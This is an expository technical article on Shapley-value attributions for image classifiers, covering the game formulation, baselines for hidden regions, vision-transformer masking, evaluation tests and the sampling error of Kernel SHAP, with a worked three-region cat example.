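# Shapley-value explanations of image models: how reliable they are and how newer estimators improve them

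## What a Shapley explanation of an image computes

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes in a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as cat, dog and brown bear. The scores don't show which parts of the picture produced them. A Shapley explanation is one way to show this, by giving each part of the picture a number that is positive if the part raised the score of a chosen class on average and negative if it lowered it. The numbers add up to the difference between that score and the score for the same class when the whole picture is hidden. Software usually displays them as a heat map laid over the image.

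Lloyd Shapley published the underlying rule in 1953 as a way to divide a group of players' joint earnings among them. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, applied it to single predictions of any classifier, treating the input features as the players, and supplied a sampling method to reduce the computation. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that several existing explanation methods share one additive form and proved that, within this form, only Shapley values have a certain set of desirable properties. They called the approach SHAP, the name most practitioners know it by.

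### From a picture to a game

Usually a program, but sometimes a person, first divides the image into regions. A region can be a single pixel, a square patch or a superpixel, which is a group of neighbouring pixels of similar colour. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) also lists object proposals and semantic masks, which follow the things in the picture more closely. Vision transformers already divide an image into a grid of patches, so *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (Covert, Kim and Lee, 2022) uses those 196 patches, each 16 by 16 pixels, as its regions.

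In game theory terms, each region is a player, and a set of regions left visible while the rest are hidden is a coalition. To find a coalition's value, the program keeps its regions, replaces everything else with a baseline such as grey, blur or pixels from other images, runs the classifier on the altered picture and records the score for one class. The value function, written $v$, assigns this score to each coalition. The regions and the value function together form the game.

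A classifier becomes a game only after someone has made these choices, as Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) state explicitly in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*. Some of the choices are easy to overlook. The class stays the same for all coalitions, so an explanation of "cat" uses the cat score even for altered pictures that the classifier would label "dog" (Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera, 2026, *Seeing Through Distractions*). That class need not be the one the classifier picked. The score may be a probability, as it is for Covert and colleagues, or a logit, as it is for Nagarajan and colleagues. A logit is the raw output from which the network computes its probabilities, and it can be negative. Switching between the two changes the game and, in general, the explanation.

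*Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (2025) gives a typical example, in which a standard segmentation routine divides a picture of a brown bear into 247 regions. The value of a coalition of regions is the probability of the correct class when the average of 50 randomly selected images replaces all the other regions.

### The formula and the axioms behind it

A region's marginal contribution is how much the value changes when that region joins a coalition. Shapley values average these contributions because the change depends on which other regions are already visible. Štrumbelj and Kononenko show why this matters with the expression "1 OR 1". The result is still 1 when the first value is hidden, so the first value looks irrelevant. The same test makes the second value look irrelevant, which leaves nothing to account for the result. A test that covers one region at a time could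 fail in the same way on a photograph of two cats, since covering one cat leaves the other visible.

Shapley's remedy is to let the region join every possible coalition of the others and take a weighted average:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all regions, $n$ is the number of regions, $i$ is the region being scored, and $\phi_i$ is its Shapley value. $S$ runs over every coalition that does not contain $i$, including the empty one, and $|S|$ is the number of regions in it. $S\cup\{i\}$ is that coalition with $i$ added, so the expression in square brackets is the marginal contribution of $i$. The exclamation mark means factorial. For example, $3!=3\times2\times1=6$, and $0!$ is defined as 1.

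The fraction is a weight, and Sarpong and Commey (2026) derive its meaning by counting in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. If the regions are revealed one at a time in a random order, $|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!$ of the $n!$ possible orders reveal the regions of $S$ first, then $i$, then the rest. The weight is therefore the probability that exactly $S$ is visible just before $i$ appears, and the Shapley value is the region's marginal contribution averaged over all orders.

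Shapley values give each coalition size the same total weight, $1/n$. With 196 patches, the single coalition with no visible patches counts as much as all the coalitions of 98 patches combined. Heavily masked images, which look unlike anything a classifier normally receives, can therefore affect the result substantially.

Why this average and not another? Shapley's answer was a set of axioms, which people now usually state as four:

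- Efficiency: the values of all the regions add up to the value of the whole image, counted from the fully hidden one.
- Symmetry: two regions that add the same amount to every coalition receive equal values.
- Dummy: a region that adds nothing to any coalition receives zero.
- Linearity: if one game is the sum of two others, each region's value in it is the sum of its values in those two. Scaling a game scales the values.

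Only the formula above satisfies all four axioms. (Shapley's own list, reproduced in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value*, has three because its first axiom covers both efficiency and dummy.) This uniqueness result is about games and doesn't establish whether a given game represents a classifier sensibly.

### A cat in three regions

Suppose a photograph of a cat is divided into three regions: the ears (1), the face (2) and the background (3). The classifier gives the following cat scores when only the listed regions are visible.

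| Visible regions | Cat score |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| 1 (ears) | 2 |
| 2 (face) | 4 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 1, 2 | 8 |
| 1, 3 | 2 |
| 2, 3 | 4 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 8 |

Three regions can appear in six orders. In the order 2, 1, 3, for instance, the face raises the score from 0 to 4, the ears raise it to 8, and the background leaves it at 8.

| Order | Ears add | Face adds | Background adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
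| 1, 3, 2 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Average | 2.83 | 4.83 | 0.33 |

The ears contribute 2, 2, 4, 4, 1 and 4 across the six orders, an average of 17/6, or 2.83. The face averages 29/6, or 4.83, and the background 2/6, or 0.33. The three values sum to 8 up to rounding, as efficiency requires. The weighted formula gives the same value for the ears without listing any orders: $\tfrac13\cdot2+\tfrac16\cdot(4+1)+\tfrac13\cdot4=2.83$.

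Simpler tests give different numbers for the same picture. Covering one region of the full image at a time lowers the score by 4 for the ears, 6 for the face and 0 for the background. These drops add up to 10, which is more than the total to be divided among the regions. Showing each region alone gives 2, 4 and 1, which add up to 7, less than the total.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko derive the Shapley value differently, from interactions. An interaction is the part of a coalition's value that arises only when certain regions are visible together. Ears and face are worth 2 and 4 alone but 8 together, so their interaction is 2. Ears and background are worth 2 together, but their separate values sum to 3, so their interaction is −1. The interaction of face and background is also −1. The single values and these pairwise interactions add up to 7, while all three regions together are worth 8, so the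 remaining 1 is the interaction of all three. Splitting each interaction equally among its members gives the ears $2+\tfrac22-\tfrac12+\tfrac13=2.83$, as before.

This route also helps show why only one attribution satisfies the axioms. Each interaction behaves like a small game whose value is nonzero only when all its members are visible. The dummy axiom gives non-members nothing, symmetry and efficiency require an equal split among the members, and linearity means the shares add up across games. Sarpong and Commey give this as the core of Shapley's uniqueness proof.

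### Why exact values need $2^n$ model runs

Each region is either visible or hidden, so every added region doubles the number of coalitions. Three regions give $2\times2\times2=8$ coalitions, and $n$ regions give $2^n$. The classifier must run once on each coalition, or more often if the baseline averages over several fillings.

In general, all of these runs are needed, because every coalition's score enters every region's value with nonzero weight. Suppose the score for ears and background together were 5 instead of 2, with everything else unchanged. The Shapley values would become 3.33, 3.83 and 0.83. Changing one of the eight scores changes the values of all three regions, and that change could not have been inferred from the other seven scores.

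Twenty regions require 1,048,576 runs, and Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about twenty regions. The 196 patches used by Covert and colleagues would require about $10^{59}$ runs. Shortcuts exist for models whose internal structure is known and convenient. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) lists exact algorithms for linear models and decision trees, among others. Games can also have regularities that make the calculation easier, but Nagarajan and colleagues think these are unlikely to hold in computer vision.

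So in practice, an estimator approximates the values by evaluating a limited number of coalitions. The best-known estimator is Kernel SHAP. For the brown bear, *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* used 50,000 samples, and each thousand took roughly an hour to collect.

### Three sources of unreliability

A heat map built this way can mislead because the game is poorly chosen, the Shapley values are estimated inaccurately, or the reader misinterprets the map. Reducing one of these problems does little to reduce the others.

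The game depends on the choice of regions and baseline. *MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026) stresses that changing the regions changes the players and therefore the explanation; superpixels, for example, may split one structure or merge several. In the cat example, suppose we merge the ears and face into one region, "head", and keep every score the same. The head alone is worth 8, the background alone 1, and both together 8, so the head receives 7.5 and the background 0.5. The background's share has grown by half, although the classifier, the photograph and the background region are unchanged. Both answers are correct, because each choice of regions defines a different game.

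The choice of baseline changes the value function, because filling in absent features differently gives the same coalitions different scores. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, therefore treat the handling of absent features as a modelling decision, not merely numerical approximation. Sarpong and Commey go further and argue, rightly it seems, that reporting a Shapley value does not specify a quantity unless the value function is also named.

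Sampling error is the gap between the estimate and the exact Shapley value of the same game. Suppose an estimator uses only two of the six orders in the cat example. If it draws (1, 2, 3) and (1, 3, 2), it gives 2 for the ears, 6 for the face and 0 for the background. If it draws (2, 3, 1) and (3, 2, 1), it gives 4, 3.5 and 0.5, which ranks the ears above the face. Both sets of values sum to 8 because averaging over any number of complete orders gives the correct total. A correct total therefore doesn't show that the explanation is correct. Drawing more samples reduces the sampling error but takes more computation, and it doesn't change the choice of regions and baseline.

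A region's Shapley value can differ from the drop in score when that region is covered. The ears have a value of 2.83, but covering them would lower the cat score by 4. The Shapley value is an average over many altered pictures, and it need not match what happens in any one of them or in the original photograph. The background has a value of 0.33 even though adding it to the ears and face changes nothing. *Null importance* (2026) states that a feature can be irrelevant once all the others are available and still contribute to smaller coalitions. The classifier may also use a region whose Shapley value is zero, because positive and negative contributions can cancel.

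Even exact Shapley values tell a user less than their axioms might suggest. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) studies methods that, like SHAP, satisfy versions of efficiency and linearity. It proves that, for sufficiently rich classes of models, one cannot conclude that a user of such scores does better than random guessing at identifying spurious features, such as a background that merely tends to appear with cats. A better estimator does not remove this limit, because the theorem applies even to exact attributions.

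## How hidden parts of the image are filled in

Because the baseline is part of the game, changing it can change the exact Shapley values. Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, show how much can depend on it with a function of two inputs:

$$f(x_p,x_q)=w\,(x_p-2)(x_q-3)$$

For $x_p=3$ and $x_q=4$ the function returns $w$. If $p$ is set to 2 and $q$ to 3 when hidden, every coalition except the full one is worth zero, and each input has a Shapley value of $w/2$. If both are set to 1 when hidden, the empty coalition is worth $2w$, $p$ alone $-2w$, $q$ alone $-w$, and both together $w$. The Shapley values are then $-w$ for $p$ and 0 for $q$.

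Both answers are exact, so with the second baseline, even unlimited computation would only bring an estimator closer to $-w$ and 0. The right baseline is easy to find in this toy function because it makes the product zero, but nobody knows the corresponding pixel values for a photograph.

### Colours, blur and inpainting

The simplest baseline is a single colour, such as black, grey or the average colour of the training images. It takes one model run per coalition and always gives the same result. However, a region that already has the baseline colour looks the same hidden or visible, so with a black baseline, a patch of pure black fur gets a Shapley value of exactly zero, however much the classifier relies on it. Flat patches also add content to the image. Ren and colleagues give the example of several blacked-out regions that together form a black line, which the network may respond to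 as a new pattern.

*Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) found that filling each superpixel with its own average colour hid less information from the classifier than using any of six fixed colours or a random colour for each superpixel. The gap grew with the number of superpixels, because a small superpixel is already nearly uniform and its average colour is close to the original.

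Blur has a similar problem. It removes fine detail but leaves the coarse shapes and colours, so a fully blurred picture of a cat may still get a fairly high cat score. The regions' Shapley values then add up to only the difference between that score and the score of the sharp picture.

Inpainting fills the gap with pixels that match the surroundings. Older algorithms extend the neighbouring colours inwards, while newer ones use a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to paint a plausible scene. The results look natural, but natural content always resembles some class. *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) points out that this pulls the prediction towards whatever the generator painted. Averaging over several fillings may help, but each extra filling requires more model runs. A good generator may also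 put back what was removed. For example, given a cat's body, it will probably paint a cat's head. Whether that is a fault depends on how "hidden" is defined.

### The marginal and the conditional value function

Two definitions compete. Let $x_S$ be the visible pixels of the image, $X_{\bar S}$ random pixels for the hidden positions, and $f$ the classifier's score for the chosen class. The marginal value function is

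$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

To estimate the classifier's average score when part of an image is hidden, a program draws other images at random, copies their pixels into the hidden positions, runs the classifier on each composite and averages the scores. The pixels copied into each composite fit each other because they come from one photograph, but they are unrelated to the visible part, so a bear's head may end up on a kitchen table.

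The conditional value function averages only over fillings that go with the visible part, in proportion to how often they do:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]$$

If the bear's head is visible, most fillings now show a bear's body and perhaps a forest.

The marginal version is easy to compute but requires the classifier to give meaningful scores to composites. The conditional version needs scores only for realistic pictures, but it requires knowing how images are distributed given any part of them. A dataset doesn't supply this directly, because hardly any two photographs share an identical patch. If only exact matches are accepted, the image itself is the only match for every non-empty coalition, so each of these coalitions is worth the full score and all regions receive the same Shapley value, whatever the classifier does. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold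 Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (Yeh, Lee and colleagues, 2022) credits this observation to Sundararajan and Najmi. In practice, a conditional explanation of an image therefore depends on a second, learned model, which makes errors of its own.

### Scores for pictures unlike any photograph

Composites and grey squares lie outside the classifier's training distribution, so ordinary training does not control its scores on them. Yeh and colleagues imagine a classifier that tends to answer "dog" when an image contains many random black pixels. With a black baseline, this tendency would strongly affect the explanation of a real dog photograph. They also describe an attack in which Slack and colleagues changed a model's behavior only on unrealistic inputs. A normal accuracy test could miss the change because the model behaved the same on ordinary data, but its Shapley explanations could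 look very different.

Blücher and colleagues measured how different fillings affect classifiers. They hid a growing number of random superpixels and tracked the probability of the class the network had assigned to the original image, taking a slow decline as a sign of a reliable filling. With average-colour patches, this probability fell quickly for a standard ResNet-50, a common image network. A second network with the same architecture but a more elaborate training procedure had learned to ignore flat patches, and the probability stayed high even on heavily covered images. The same filling can therefore be a reasonable baseline for one network and a poor one for another, and you can't tell which by looking at the altered image.

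The method of filling in hidden parts affected this reliability score, which runs from 0 to 1, more than the other design choices compared, with a typical spread of 0.188. The spread was 0.074 for the number of superpixels, 0.055 for the choice of network and 0.037 for the shape of the superpixels.

However, a good score can mean either that the classifier handles the gap well or that the filling didn't fully hide the region, since any remaining traces of the cat also keep the cat probability high.

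Ren and colleagues tested more directly whether regions were properly hidden, using the interactions that can be combined into the Shapley value. Hiding a region should remove every interaction that involves it and create no new ones. They measured the interactions that remained or newly appeared in masked images, relative to those in the original images, so lower values are better.

| Baseline | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) |
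|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.17 | 0.66 |
| Average value | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Blur | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Conditional | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Learned by their method | 0.22 | 0.12 |

The average value did well on digits but was the worst baseline on photographs, so good results on one dataset don't justify using a baseline by default on another. The learned baseline's low numbers are not very surprising, since Ren and colleagues designed it to meet this criterion. The images in both datasets are at most 32 pixels wide, and the ranking might change for full-size photographs.

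### Should the filling fit the visible part?

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue against using the conditional version to avoid unrealistic pictures. Their example has two inputs that are always equal, both 0 or both 1 with equal probability, and a model that returns the first. For the input (1, 1), the output is 1 and the average output is 1/2, which leaves a difference of 1/2 to divide between the inputs. The marginal version gives all of it to the first input. The conditional version gives each input 1/4, even though the model ignores the second, because knowing the second input is enough to infer the first.

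The dummy axiom doesn't rule this out because it applies to the game, and the second input does add something in the conditional game. Sundararajan and Najmi had already noticed the problem, and Janzing and colleagues add a causal argument. They argue that a program's inputs cause its output, regardless of the causal relations in the outside world. To learn what an input does, one should therefore set it directly and let the others vary as they normally would, which gives the marginal formula. On their view, the marginal formula that Lundberg and Lee's software used only as an approximation is better than the conditional one Lundberg and Lee had proposed.

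Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2021), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, argue instead that explanations based on unrealistic inputs are often incorrect and can hide a model's implicit dependence on sensitive features. An example in Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2024), *Error Analysis of Shapley Value-Based Model Explanations*, illustrates the concern. The first input is always twice the second, as with one price in two currencies, and both average zero. The formulas $10x_1+x_2$ and $x_1+19x_2$ therefore agree on every input that can occur. For the input (2, 1), both return 21. Yet the marginal version attributes 20 to the first input and 1 to the second under the first formula, but 2 and 19 under the second formula.

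Neighbouring pixels are almost redundant. Two networks could agree on every real photograph and still receive different marginal heat maps, because their scores differ on the unrealistic composites used to compute those maps.

Zhao and colleagues describe the choice as one between being true to the model and being true to the data. This seems right, so the choice depends on the purpose of the explanation. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether its X-ray classifier uses a label in the corner of the film. A conditional explanation might credit the label merely because it tends to appear with the disease, so Janzing and colleagues have the better argument here. However, their argument assumes that the classifier's scores on composites are informative, which is doubtful for images. The conditional version is the natural choice for someone who wants to know which parts of an X-ray carry information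 about the diagnosis, provided that the learned model behind it is accurate.

### Hiding patches inside a vision transformer

Vision transformers make it possible to leave a patch out without painting over it. Such a network turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. In its attention layers, every token takes in a weighted mixture of information from all tokens. Covert and colleagues set the weights of hidden tokens to zero:

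$$A=\operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}-(1-M)\cdot\infty}{\sqrt{h}}\right)$$

The product $QK^{\top}$ contains a raw score for each pair of tokens, and $h$ is a scaling constant. The mask $M$ has a 1 in the columns of visible tokens and a 0 in those of hidden ones. The softmax function turns raw scores into weights by taking exponentials, so subtracting infinity from a score makes its weight zero. With this mask in every layer, the prediction is the same as if the hidden patches had never entered the network.

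This solves the problem of choosing a colour, but a network trained on complete images still has no practice with 20 scattered patches. Covert and colleagues therefore fine-tune a copy of the classifier on images with missing patches. If $f$ is the original and $g$ the copy, the training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{S}\Bigl[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(f(x)\,\|\,g(x_S)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the copy's class probabilities for the partial image are from the original's probabilities for the whole image. For each training example, the program picks the number of visible patches, with all numbers equally likely, and then picks the patches at random. This equal chance suits the Shapley formula, which gives every coalition size the same total weight.

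The copy can't reproduce the full prediction from a few patches, since many different images contain them. Covert and colleagues prove that its best possible output is the average of the original's predictions over all images with those patches, $\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S]$, which is the conditional value function. A classifier trained with masking therefore estimates this function in a single run, without generating any pixels.

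To test the effect, the researchers removed random patches from everyday photographs, pet photographs and bone X-rays and measured how far the predictions diverged from those for the full image. With fewer than a quarter of the patches missing, most methods kept the divergence small even without fine-tuning. When more were missing, the predictions of the untuned networks diverged further, whether the patches were hidden by masking attention, set to zero or replaced with patches from other images. Fine-tuning gave the best results at every level of removal. It worked about equally well with masked attention and with zeroed patches, which suggests that training on images with missing patches matters more than how the patches are removed. The fine-tuned networks had some advantage in this comparison because the test used the same divergence that their training minimised. Accuracy on the true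 labels showed a similar pattern.

Yeh and colleagues raise two objections to learned copies of this kind. The first is that a copy flexible enough to fit its training data perfectly reproduces the exact-match calculation described above, in which all regions come out equal. They prove this for a squared-error loss, and the same reasoning appears to apply here. Strong regularisation, which limits how closely the copy can fit its data, may prevent this. The second objection, which is harder to avoid, is that the copy learns only from the original's predictions on complete, real images, so it contains no information about how the original responds to anything else. Its Shapley values therefore describe what the visible patches reveal about the original's prediction, not what the original does when patches are missing.

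### Generated fillings and weighted values

Another way to approximate the conditional version is to learn the distribution of the missing pixels and sample from it. Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Energy-Based Model for Accurate Estimation of Shapley Values in Feature Attribution*, call their version EmSHAP. One network assigns an "energy" to each combination of visible and hidden pixels, with low energy for likely combinations:

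$$p(x_{\bar S}\mid x_S)\approx\frac{e^{-g_\theta(x_{\bar S},\,x_S)}}{Z}$$

Here $g_\theta$ is the energy and $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Calculating $Z$ exactly would mean summing over every possible filling, so the program estimates it from likely fillings proposed by a second network. During training, the share of hidden inputs rises from 20% to 80%, so the networks start with easy cases. The value of a coalition is the classifier's average score over fillings drawn from the learned distribution.

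The only image dataset in the EmSHAP tests was MNIST digits, shrunk to 14 by 14 pixels so that each image had 196 regions. EmSHAP scored 0.965 on a test that adds important pixels first (higher is better) and 0.037 on one that removes them first (lower is better). Kernel SHAP scored 0.861 and 0.134. VAEAC, an older generator of conditional fillings, did worse than both, with 0.714 and 0.447, so the conditional approach doesn't guarantee a better result.

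These figures don't show that EmSHAP estimates Shapley values more accurately. Lu and colleagues had no exact values to compare with, and Kernel SHAP was estimating a different quantity, the marginal Shapley value. Their theoretical error bound doesn't show this either, since it assumes the learned distribution is already close to the true one. Digits on a plain background are also much easier to complete than photographs.

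Yeh and colleagues propose changing the value function. They set out axioms requiring it to reflect both the model and the data distribution, and prove that only one function satisfies them. They call the result joint-baseline Shapley. It accounts for both the model's output on the altered input and how probable that input is, so changing the model in regions where real data almost never occur has little influence on the explanation. They argue that this protects against manipulation, and that both the marginal and the conditional versions are vulnerable to it. The method requires an estimate of how probable an image is, which is hard to obtain for photographs.

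### Insertion and deletion tests

Exact Shapley values are usually impractical to compute, so researchers often judge a heat map by how the class score changes as they hide or reveal regions in the map's order of importance. A deletion test hides regions one at a time, starting with the most important, and plots the score. A good map should make the score fall quickly, so a smaller area under the curve is better. An insertion test starts from a hidden image and reveals the most important regions first, so a larger area is better. Both tests need a baseline for the hidden regions, so they have all the problems described above.

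Covert and colleagues used their classifier, which was trained with masking, for this purpose. On everyday photographs, removing patches in random order gave an area of 0.951, because the objects were large and the classifier handled missing patches well. Random insertion also gave 0.951, which left little room for improvement, and the best method, a network trained to predict Shapley values, reached 0.985. Deletion separated the methods more clearly, and the same network lowered the area to 0.691.

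A less suitable filling may lower the score by making the picture strange, even if the hidden regions were unimportant. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) repeated deletion tests with zeros and with random noise, and concluded that the score falls both because the picture becomes strange and because important regions are removed.

The choice of filling can change which attribution method ranks first. Blücher and colleagues varied the filling and the order of removal when they ranked three widely used methods that don't sample coalitions: integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and saliency maps.

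| Filling | Removed first | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels from training images | Most important | Integrated gradients | LRP | Saliency |
| Pixels from training images | Least important | LRP | Saliency | Integrated gradients |
| Diffusion model | Most important | LRP | Saliency | Integrated gradients |
| Diffusion model | Least important | Integrated gradients | LRP | Saliency |

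Integrated gradients ranks first twice and last twice, so someone could promote or dismiss it by choosing a suitable and still respectable setup. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* demonstrates this kind of manipulation on several datasets through harmless-looking changes in settings, and suggests ranking the methods across many settings instead of one.

Blücher and colleagues suggest a different fix, called symmetric relevance gain. It is the area under the curve when the least important regions are hidden first, minus the area when the most important are hidden first. A filling that ruins the prediction early lowers both curves, so the subtraction removes much of that effect. They report consistent rankings across 40 combinations of filling, superpixels and network.

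In *Smooth-edged Perturbations Improve Perturbation-based Image Explanations*, Pihlgren and Främling (2024) used this measure on three ImageNet classifiers to find out which part of an explanation method matters most. With the SHAP formula, replacing a square grid with superpixels raised the score from 14.6 to 17.5 per cent. They hid regions with soft edges, and weighting each pixel by how much it had faded raised the score further, to 18.3 per cent. Under the same conditions, three other attribution formulas scored between 17.6 and 18.8 per cent, so the choice of formula made less difference than the way they divided the image.

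Even a neutral filling leaves the outline of the gap visible. Covert and colleagues ran a stricter version of the deletion test, in which they retrained classifiers on images without the most important patches. Several simpler methods beat their Shapley explanations, probably because the shape and position of the missing patches still revealed what had been there. When the researchers withheld the position of each patch from the network, the Shapley explanations again produced the fastest drop in accuracy, at least while few patches were missing.

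A low score on an insertion test can also come from a mismatch between the test and Shapley values, rather than from the filling or the estimate. The test rewards finding a small set of patches that is enough on its own, but Shapley values also reflect what a patch adds to much larger coalitions, so even exact values may score poorly. Sumiyasu (2024), in *Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions*, revealed just 4% of the patches in ImageNet pictures that the classifier had originally got right. Accuracy was 25% when the patches were chosen by Shapley value and 90% when they were chosen by a method that looks for groups that work well together.

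## Kernel SHAP and its sampling error

Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee published with the SHAP framework, estimates Shapley values by regression. It fits a simple formula to the classifier's scores for a sample of coalitions. The formula gives each region one coefficient and predicts a coalition's score by adding the coefficients of its visible regions.

### The algorithm step by step

Let $n$ be the number of regions and $m$ the number of coalitions in the sample. The program does the following:

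1. It runs the classifier on the fully hidden image and on the complete image.
2. It draws $m$ other coalitions at random.
3. It runs the classifier on each of them and records the scores.
4. It finds the $n$ coefficients that best reproduce these scores, while requiring them to add up to the difference between the two scores from step 1.
5. It returns the coefficients as the estimated Shapley values.

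If $S_1,\dots,S_m$ are the sampled coalitions, step 4 minimises

$$\sum_{t=1}^{m}\Bigl(v(S_t)-v(\emptyset)-\sum_{i\in S_t}\phi_i\Bigr)^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi_i=v(N)-v(\emptyset)$$

The draw in step 2 is not uniform. The chance of drawing a coalition $S$ is proportional to the Shapley kernel, which gives the method its name:

$$\pi(S)=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

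Here $\binom{n}{|S|}$ is the number of coalitions of size $|S|$. The kernel is infinite for the empty and full coalitions, so they enter the fit as hard constraints, as Sarpong and Commey explain. The other coalitions have equal weight in the sum above because the kernel already determines how often each is sampled.

The kernel gives the most weight to very small and very large coalitions. With 196 patches, about 17% of the draws show or hide a single patch, while only 0.17% show exactly 98. The score of a one-patch coalition gives direct information about that patch's coefficient, while the score of a 98-patch coalition gives information only about the sum of 98 coefficients.

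### Why the regression gives Shapley values

If Kernel SHAP could use every coalition, each weighted by $\pi(S)$, the best-fitting coefficients would be exactly the Shapley values. Covert and Lee (2021), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, trace this result to Charnes, Golany, Keane and Rousseau (1988).

The theorem is easiest to see by comparing two regions, $i$ and $j$. Setting the derivatives of the weighted regression to zero gives

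$$\phi_i-\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})\bigr]$$

The right-hand side is the average effect of showing $i$ instead of $j$ while the other visible regions stay the same. Subtracting the Shapley formula for $j$ from the one for $i$ gives the same expression. The fitted coefficients therefore have the same pairwise differences as the Shapley values, and since they also have the same total, the two sets are equal.

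In the cat example, showing the ears instead of the face lowers the score from 4 to 2, whether or not the background is visible. The average effect is therefore −2, which equals 2.83 − 4.83.

### The cat example as a regression

With three regions, the kernel gives all six partial coalitions the same weight, 1/3. The coefficients must add up to 8, so each coalition sets a target for exactly one region. The ears alone score 2, so one target for the ears is 2. The face and background together score 4, which leaves 8 − 4 = 4 as a second target for the ears.

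| Region | Target from showing it alone | Target from hiding it alone | Average | Fitted coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ears | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2.83 |
| Face | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4.83 |
| Background | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.33 |

The averages add up to 8.5, which is 0.5 too much, so the fit subtracts 1/6 from each region's average, giving the exact Shapley values.

Suppose the sample contains only {ears}, {face} and {ears, face}. The targets are 2 for the ears, 4 for the face and 0 for the background. Their sum is 2 less than the total of 8, so the fit adds 0.67 to each and returns 2.67, 4.67 and 0.67. If the sample instead contains {ears}, {background} and {ears, background}, the targets are 2, 6 and 1. Their sum is 1 more than the total, so the fit subtracts 0.33 from each and returns 1.67, 5.67 and 0.67.

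Both results add up to 8, but the value for the ears differs by one point. The first sample also shows that an estimate can violate an axiom. Its three scores would be the same in a game where the background adds nothing to any coalition. The dummy axiom requires a value of zero for the background in that game, but the fit would still return 0.67.

### Where the error comes from

No set of three coefficients can match all the scores in the cat example. With the exact Shapley values, the formula predicts 3.17 for ears and background, where the classifier gives 2, and 7.67 for ears and face, where the classifier gives 8. These misfits come from interactions, which a sum of separate contributions can't represent. When the regression uses every coalition, the misfits balance out. A sample leaves out some coalitions and may repeat others, so the coefficients shift to fit the ones it includes.

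Mayer and Wüthrich (2025) point out in *Shapley Values* that Kernel SHAP has no sampling error if the value function is a plain sum, with no interactions between features, and the sample determines a unique solution to the regression. An image model's value function is unlikely to be a plain sum.

The error can also affect the scores of regions that take no part in the complicated interactions. Mayer and Wüthrich built a five-player game in which two players had a simple joint effect and the other three interacted in a more complicated way. The two groups did not interact with each other. Using 100 random coalitions and their complements (the same coalitions with visible and hidden swapped), Kernel SHAP estimated the value of one of the simple players as −0.859 instead of the exact −0.815. In an image, a patch of sky with a small, steady effect could get a wrong score because of interactions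 among patches of the cat.

### Samples that are too small

A small sample may not determine every coefficient. Suppose the program draws only {ears} and {face, background}. The target values for the ears from these two coalitions are 2 and 4, so the best fit is 3. The face and background share the remaining 5, but any split fits equally well, whether the face gets 5 and the background 0 or the reverse.

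To determine all coefficients, the sample must contain at least $n-1$ coalitions that each add new information, or 195 for an image with 196 patches. Even a larger sample may fail if it contains too many repeats or complements. In the cat example, three independent draws fail to determine the coefficients one time in nine, and ten draws fail about one time in 20,000. Just above the minimum, the answer is unique but can be very unstable, because small misfits may cause large changes in the coefficients.

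This also answers whether Kernel SHAP is unbiased, meaning correct on average over many samples, a question Covert and Lee left open. Mayer and Wüthrich note that independent draws can produce a sample without a unique solution, however large $m$ is. The average is then not well defined, so one can't strictly call the estimator unbiased.

### Bias and variance

In practice the bias matters much less than the scatter between samples. Covert and Lee split the expected squared error of the estimates $\hat\phi$ into two parts:

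$$\mathbb{E}\|\hat\phi-\phi\|^2=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\|\hat\phi-\mathbb{E}\hat\phi\|^2}_{\text{variance}}+\underbrace{\|\mathbb{E}\hat\phi-\phi\|^2}_{\text{squared bias}}$$

Variance measures how much estimates from different samples scatter around their own average, and bias measures how far that average is from the exact values. When Covert and Lee explained one prediction from a dataset of census incomes 250 times, nearly all the error came from variance.

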